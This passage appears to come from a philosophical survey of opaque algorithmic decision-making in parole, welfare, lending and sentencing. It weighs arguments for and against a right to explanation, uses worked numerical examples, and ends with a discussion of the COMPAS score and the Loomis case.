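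### Which jobs an opaque program can do

Buijsman divides the arguments for explainability into two kinds. Outcome-based arguments are about whether decisions turn out well. Procedural arguments are about how an institution treats people, which can matter even if the outcomes are the same.

People who think a sufficiently accurate program needs no explanation usually appeal to outcomes, and Buijsman's reply also appeals to outcomes. A program's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, as the hotel reviews show. It also doesn't measure how well an institution will correct its mistakes later. Explanations might help with both. Buijsman admits that the common kinds have made little difference in experiments, but explanations designed to make a program's answers easier to check have sometimes worked. In a study by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot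 that later became less accurate. Those who had received only answers kept relying on it as much as before, and the more people had relied on it at first, the worse they did overall.

Despite these reasons to want explanations, Buijsman would restrict opaque programs rather than ban them. He wants to keep them away from decisions that closely match their output, as when a program recommends refusing a loan and an official only has to agree. He gives three examples of better arrangements.

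| Setting | What the program does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests | Doctors diagnose the patient from the test results |
| Breast cancer screening | Reads each scan independently of a radiologist, and either can call for further tests | Doctors carry out the tests and make the diagnosis |
| Health insurance | Approves claims with a high enough score | Employees examine all the other claims without its help |

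In each arrangement, people can explain the decision that matters most without explaining the program. For example, an employee who rejects an insurance claim can tell the customer why.

Parole boards could copy the insurance company by letting a program release the safest prisoners and hearing the other cases without seeing any scores. But the board would still know that the program had not cleared these prisoners. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prisoners would commit a violent crime if released, and the program clears 400 prisoners, of whom only 20 are dangerous. The other 600 include 280 dangerous prisoners, so their average risk is about 47%, compared with 30% for the whole group. A board that knows this has reason to be more suspicious of everyone it hears, and a prisoner can't easily answer a suspicion that comes from a program nobody mentions. Releasing the wrong prisoner can also lead to someone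 else's death, a risk that doesn't arise when a program pays insurance claims.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. A critic would need a procedural argument.

### Informed self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) develops the best-known argument of this kind. It begins with Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is under arrest but never learns what he is accused of. A teacher in Washington, D.C., faced a milder version of his problem. In 2009 the city introduced a program to evaluate teachers, and it fired some of them partly because of the results. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

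Vredenburgh argues that people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, plan one's conduct around the rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can stand up for themselves in this way. Since people usually need explanations to do so, and institutions can provide them without an excessive burden, Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations.

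Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something has gone wrong. Several employers rejected Behm after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have that kind of help, and they could learn their score without knowing what employers thought it measured or why using it might be unfair.

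The right she proposes requires institutions to state the main rules, give the reasons for them and tell people what they can generally do to satisfy them. Institutions must also provide free experts to help people use this information. The right is more modest than it sounds, because institutions don't have to trace how they reached each decision.

One of her examples shows how useful a general rule can be. An Australian program for detecting overpaid welfare benefits treated people's yearly income as if they had earned it evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in half a year and claims benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. The program counts $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she claimed benefits, so she receives a demand for repayment. If the picker knows the rule, she can prove the mistake with her payslips, without knowing anything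 else about how the program handled her case.

An opaque program may have no rule this simple. Vredenburgh allows institutions to describe complex programs approximately, especially programs that distribute benefits. But when a high-stakes decision imposes harm on people or concerns something they are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave them unable to understand how to comply.

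Only part of her argument applies to parole. A prisoner can't change his age at his first arrest, so learning that it raised his score doesn't help him plan. But it may help him argue that the board is treating him unfairly, particularly if he grew up in a place where the police arrested boys for minor things.

### Is there a general right to an explanation?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right. They think the explanations people have in mind are superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to achieve what matters. The Australian case supports them to some extent, because a good audit could have revealed the faulty assumption and stopped the program for everyone, including people who would never have asked for an explanation.

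They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity alone doesn't rule out a right. Few defendants need an interpreter, but a court must provide one for those who do. However, a court can easily tell who needs an interpreter, whereas nobody knows in advance which decisions an explanation would show to be unjustified. This could be a reason to offer explanations widely when they are easy to provide, though it is a weaker reason when they are hard to provide or unreliable.

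In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz raise a problem for the interest in self-advocacy. An explanation serves this interest only if it is true and people can check it. But in some decisions, decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, and requiring such explanations then conflicts with accuracy. For example, a university choosing a researcher can easily check how many papers each candidate has published, but it can't give a rejected candidate similar proof that another's ideas were more original. If it considered only what candidates could verify, it would probably appoint worse researchers. Cordasco and Véliz argue that something similar is true of AI systems.

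Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, and that when institutions do owe them, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) also bases such a right on trust. Cordasco and Véliz's criticism is stronger against a right to explanations from employers than from courts and parole boards. A state that keeps someone in prison has to act lawfully and fairly, so even on their view it may owe him a detailed explanation.

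Perhaps what people need is a justification. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate how this differs from an explanation with a bank's program that predicts whether borrowers will default. One applicant starts from a score of 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which makes 0.8, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can see from this how the program reached its score, but not why a score of 0.8 should disqualify anyone.

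Babic and colleagues also defend a right to justification over a right to explanation. They imagine a program that places a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. He needs to know whether his place is defensible, given factors such as how urgently he and others need a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed. On their view, an institution can show this without knowing how the program ranked him. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a judge's opinion, not what actually led the judge to the decision.

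This would give Tom something to challenge, but it could also hide a mistake. Suppose the program ranked him low because someone had entered the wrong age, and the hospital later found good medical reasons for the same place in the queue. Those reasons might show that the result was acceptable, but not that the original decision was well-grounded. In the Chenery case, the Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on grounds the agency had not used.

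### Are people any easier to understand?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque programs hold them to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. The reasons a judge sincerely gives for a sentence may have had little to do with how the judge reached it.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument in two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent.

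The first premise is plausible if transparency means access to the real causes of a decision. But one can ask a parole board member whether a job offer would change her mind, and she can consider it even if nobody foresaw the question. Many risk scores depend only on answers to a fixed list of questions. A language model could read the job offer, though its explanation of why it changed its answer might be no more accurate than hers.

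The second premise is weaker. If people and programs are equally opaque, one can worry about both. Courts already try to make up for the opacity of judges by requiring reasons, hearing appeals and removing judges with a personal interest in a case. There may also be reasons to hold programs to a higher standard, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which they think this is right. Scale seems a good reason, because a harsh judge affects only the people in that judge's court, whereas a program that every court in a state uses will repeat the same mistake in all of them.

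Programs also have an advantage because we can rerun them on the same case with the defendant's race changed, whereas we can't make a judge forget the case and decide it again. So Zerilli and colleagues have a good answer to people who object to opacity only in machines, but not to people who want a way to contest decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

### When the program makes fewer mistakes

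Anyone who argues against relying on opaque programs has to consider that refusing to use them may hurt more people. Suppose again, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 prisoners would commit a violent crime if released. The board can keep deciding by itself, hand the decisions to an opaque program, or use the program and let prisoners present new information to an appeal panel.

| Who decides | Dangerous prisoners released | Harmless prisoners refused | All mistakes |
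|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| The program | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| The program, with appeals | 105 | 150 | 255 |

The program makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the board, so we don't need to decide which kind is worse. If the evidence supports these figures and the board keeps deciding by itself, it can expect to release 30 more people who will commit violent crimes, and to keep 70 more harmless people in prison, than if it used the program. If nothing else matters, prospectivism implies that the board has a duty to use the program. The board would still have this duty even though nobody understands the program, since the victims of those 30 people would be unlikely to accept that as an excuse.

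To resist this conclusion, a critic has to argue that prisoners have a claim to a hearing that doesn't depend on whether hearings reduce mistakes, and that this claim is weighty enough to justify 100 extra mistakes. That is hard to defend. A harmless prisoner has a 40% chance of staying in prison if the board decides and a 30% chance if the program does, and many prisoners would surely give up the hearing for the lower risk.

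The third option makes the critic's task much easier. The program refuses 420 prisoners, half of them harmless, and the panel then releases 60 of the harmless prisoners and 15 of the dangerous ones. This still beats the board on both counts, and it beats the program alone unless releasing a dangerous prisoner is more than four times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If it is, or if the panel were worse at telling harmless prisoners from dangerous ones, a critic who wants appeals would again have to claim that prisoners are owed a hearing for its own sake. But that claim is far more plausible when it has to justify only a few extra mistakes.

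Real figures like these are hard to get, because nobody finds out what prisoners who were refused release would have done if released. Comparing boards can provide some evidence if cases go to them at random and some release many more prisoners than others. The test also has to cover the program and the board working together, because a board that treats the program's answer as advice may get worse results than either would alone.

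An algorithm's error rate can also fail to reveal an injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, imagine a mortgage lender whose program accurately predicts who will repay. It gives the same score to a single mother whose career has suffered because she can't find affordable childcare and to someone without that disadvantage. They argue that treating these two people alike is procedurally unjust because their cases differ. They also warn against "doxastic negligence", or adopting beliefs too quickly on uncertain evidence from such programs.

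But the lender's belief about the mother's risk is accurate by hypothesis, so her complaint must be about what the lender does with that belief. She could make the same complaint against a human lender who used the same criteria. Critics could also argue that a just decision must take account of why someone is a high risk, but that argument is not about opacity.

### Adopting a system and deciding a case

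So far the argument has been about whether to adopt a program. A prison service makes that decision once, or reviews it every few years, and its officials then make thousands of decisions about particular prisoners. The evidence for adopting the program is mostly its record and the records of the alternatives. The evidence in a particular case includes the program's score and everything else the official knows about the prisoner.

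One might think that only the decision to adopt an algorithm needs good grounds. Buijsman connects outcome-based views of this kind with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a trial procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, and following it properly justifies each verdict, including the wrong ones. Similarly, a well-chosen algorithm would justify every decision officials made by following it.

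This seems right for mistakes that nobody could have noticed. But suppose the program rates a prisoner as high-risk, and the official handling his case reads a medical report saying he had a stroke last month and can no longer walk. The program doesn't take strokes into account. The official refuses parole anyway because the policy is to follow the score. The prison service may have had excellent grounds for adopting the program, but this refusal is not well-grounded. The evidence supports it only if the official ignores the medical report, and a well-grounded decision can't depend on ignoring evidence one has.

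A defender of the policy will reply that officials who are allowed to overrule the score will often do so for bad reasons. Suppose officials overrule the program in 100 cases and are right in 40 of them. They correct 40 mistakes and make 60 new ones, so the service would make fewer mistakes if it forbade them to overrule the program. An official who knows this record has good reason to distrust her own hunches. But the record is weak evidence about prisoners who have just had a stroke, and she can see why a stroke matters without relying on a hunch.

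The service can allow for both problems when it adopts the program. It can tell officials to follow the score in ordinary cases, list the kinds of new fact that may override it, and let officials consider others that nobody anticipated. It also needs someone to look for such facts, and the prisoner is often the person most likely to know them. Hearing him is therefore a way to gather evidence as well as to respect him. Smart and colleagues separate the justification of beliefs from contestability, which they treat as a moral requirement. But contestability can also affect justification, because a board that can't hear an objection may miss evidence it could easily have had.

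So both decisions must be well grounded, although officials don't have to repeat the work behind adopting the program. If an official has checked the file, heard the prisoner and found nothing that the program missed, she can rely on the score because of the evidence that led the service to adopt the program. If the service never tested the program, her careful work on the file can't make the score good evidence. She could still make a well-grounded decision by setting the score aside and relying on whatever else she knows.

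### The COMPAS score

COMPAS is opaque largely because its maker treats how it calculates scores as a trade secret. Secrecy doesn't make a prediction more accurate, so better results can't justify this kind of opacity. A court that wanted defendants to be able to challenge how a program scores them could ask for one with a published formula, and would need evidence that COMPAS was better before choosing it instead.

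A court also needs to know what the score predicts. Smart and colleagues note that COMPAS is supposed to predict whether people will commit another crime, but more accurately predicts whether the police will arrest them again. Suppose 40% of the people released into each of two districts commit another crime. The police arrest half of these reoffenders in one district and a quarter in the other, so the re-arrest rates are 20% and 10%. A program that predicted re-arrest perfectly would rate people from the first district as twice as risky, although they were no more dangerous. Testing the program against arrest records would not reveal the problem.

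How a court uses the score matters as well. Wisconsin's Supreme Court noted that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, so evidence that it works well for planning a prisoner's supervision would not on its own justify using it to set a prison term. The score is also based on what other people with similar characteristics did. A parole board can use such figures to estimate a risk without accusing the prisoner of anything, unlike a court that finds someone liable for gatecrashing because most of the crowd did not pay. But a sentence is at least partly punishment for a particular crime, and what similar people went on to do is not evidence of how serious that crime was.

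Loomis could partly contest his score. The court pointed out that he could check the answers and public records behind it and give the judge other information about himself. But he could not find out how the program had weighted the facts, so he could not argue that it had weighted them badly.

Whether Loomis's sentence was well-grounded depends on what the COMPAS score contributed. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without it. If that is true, and the other reasons were good enough, the sentence could be well-grounded even if the score was worthless. But then consulting COMPAS did not help the judge decide. If a different score could have changed the sentence, the judge needed good evidence that COMPAS was reliable for that purpose and for defendants like Loomis.
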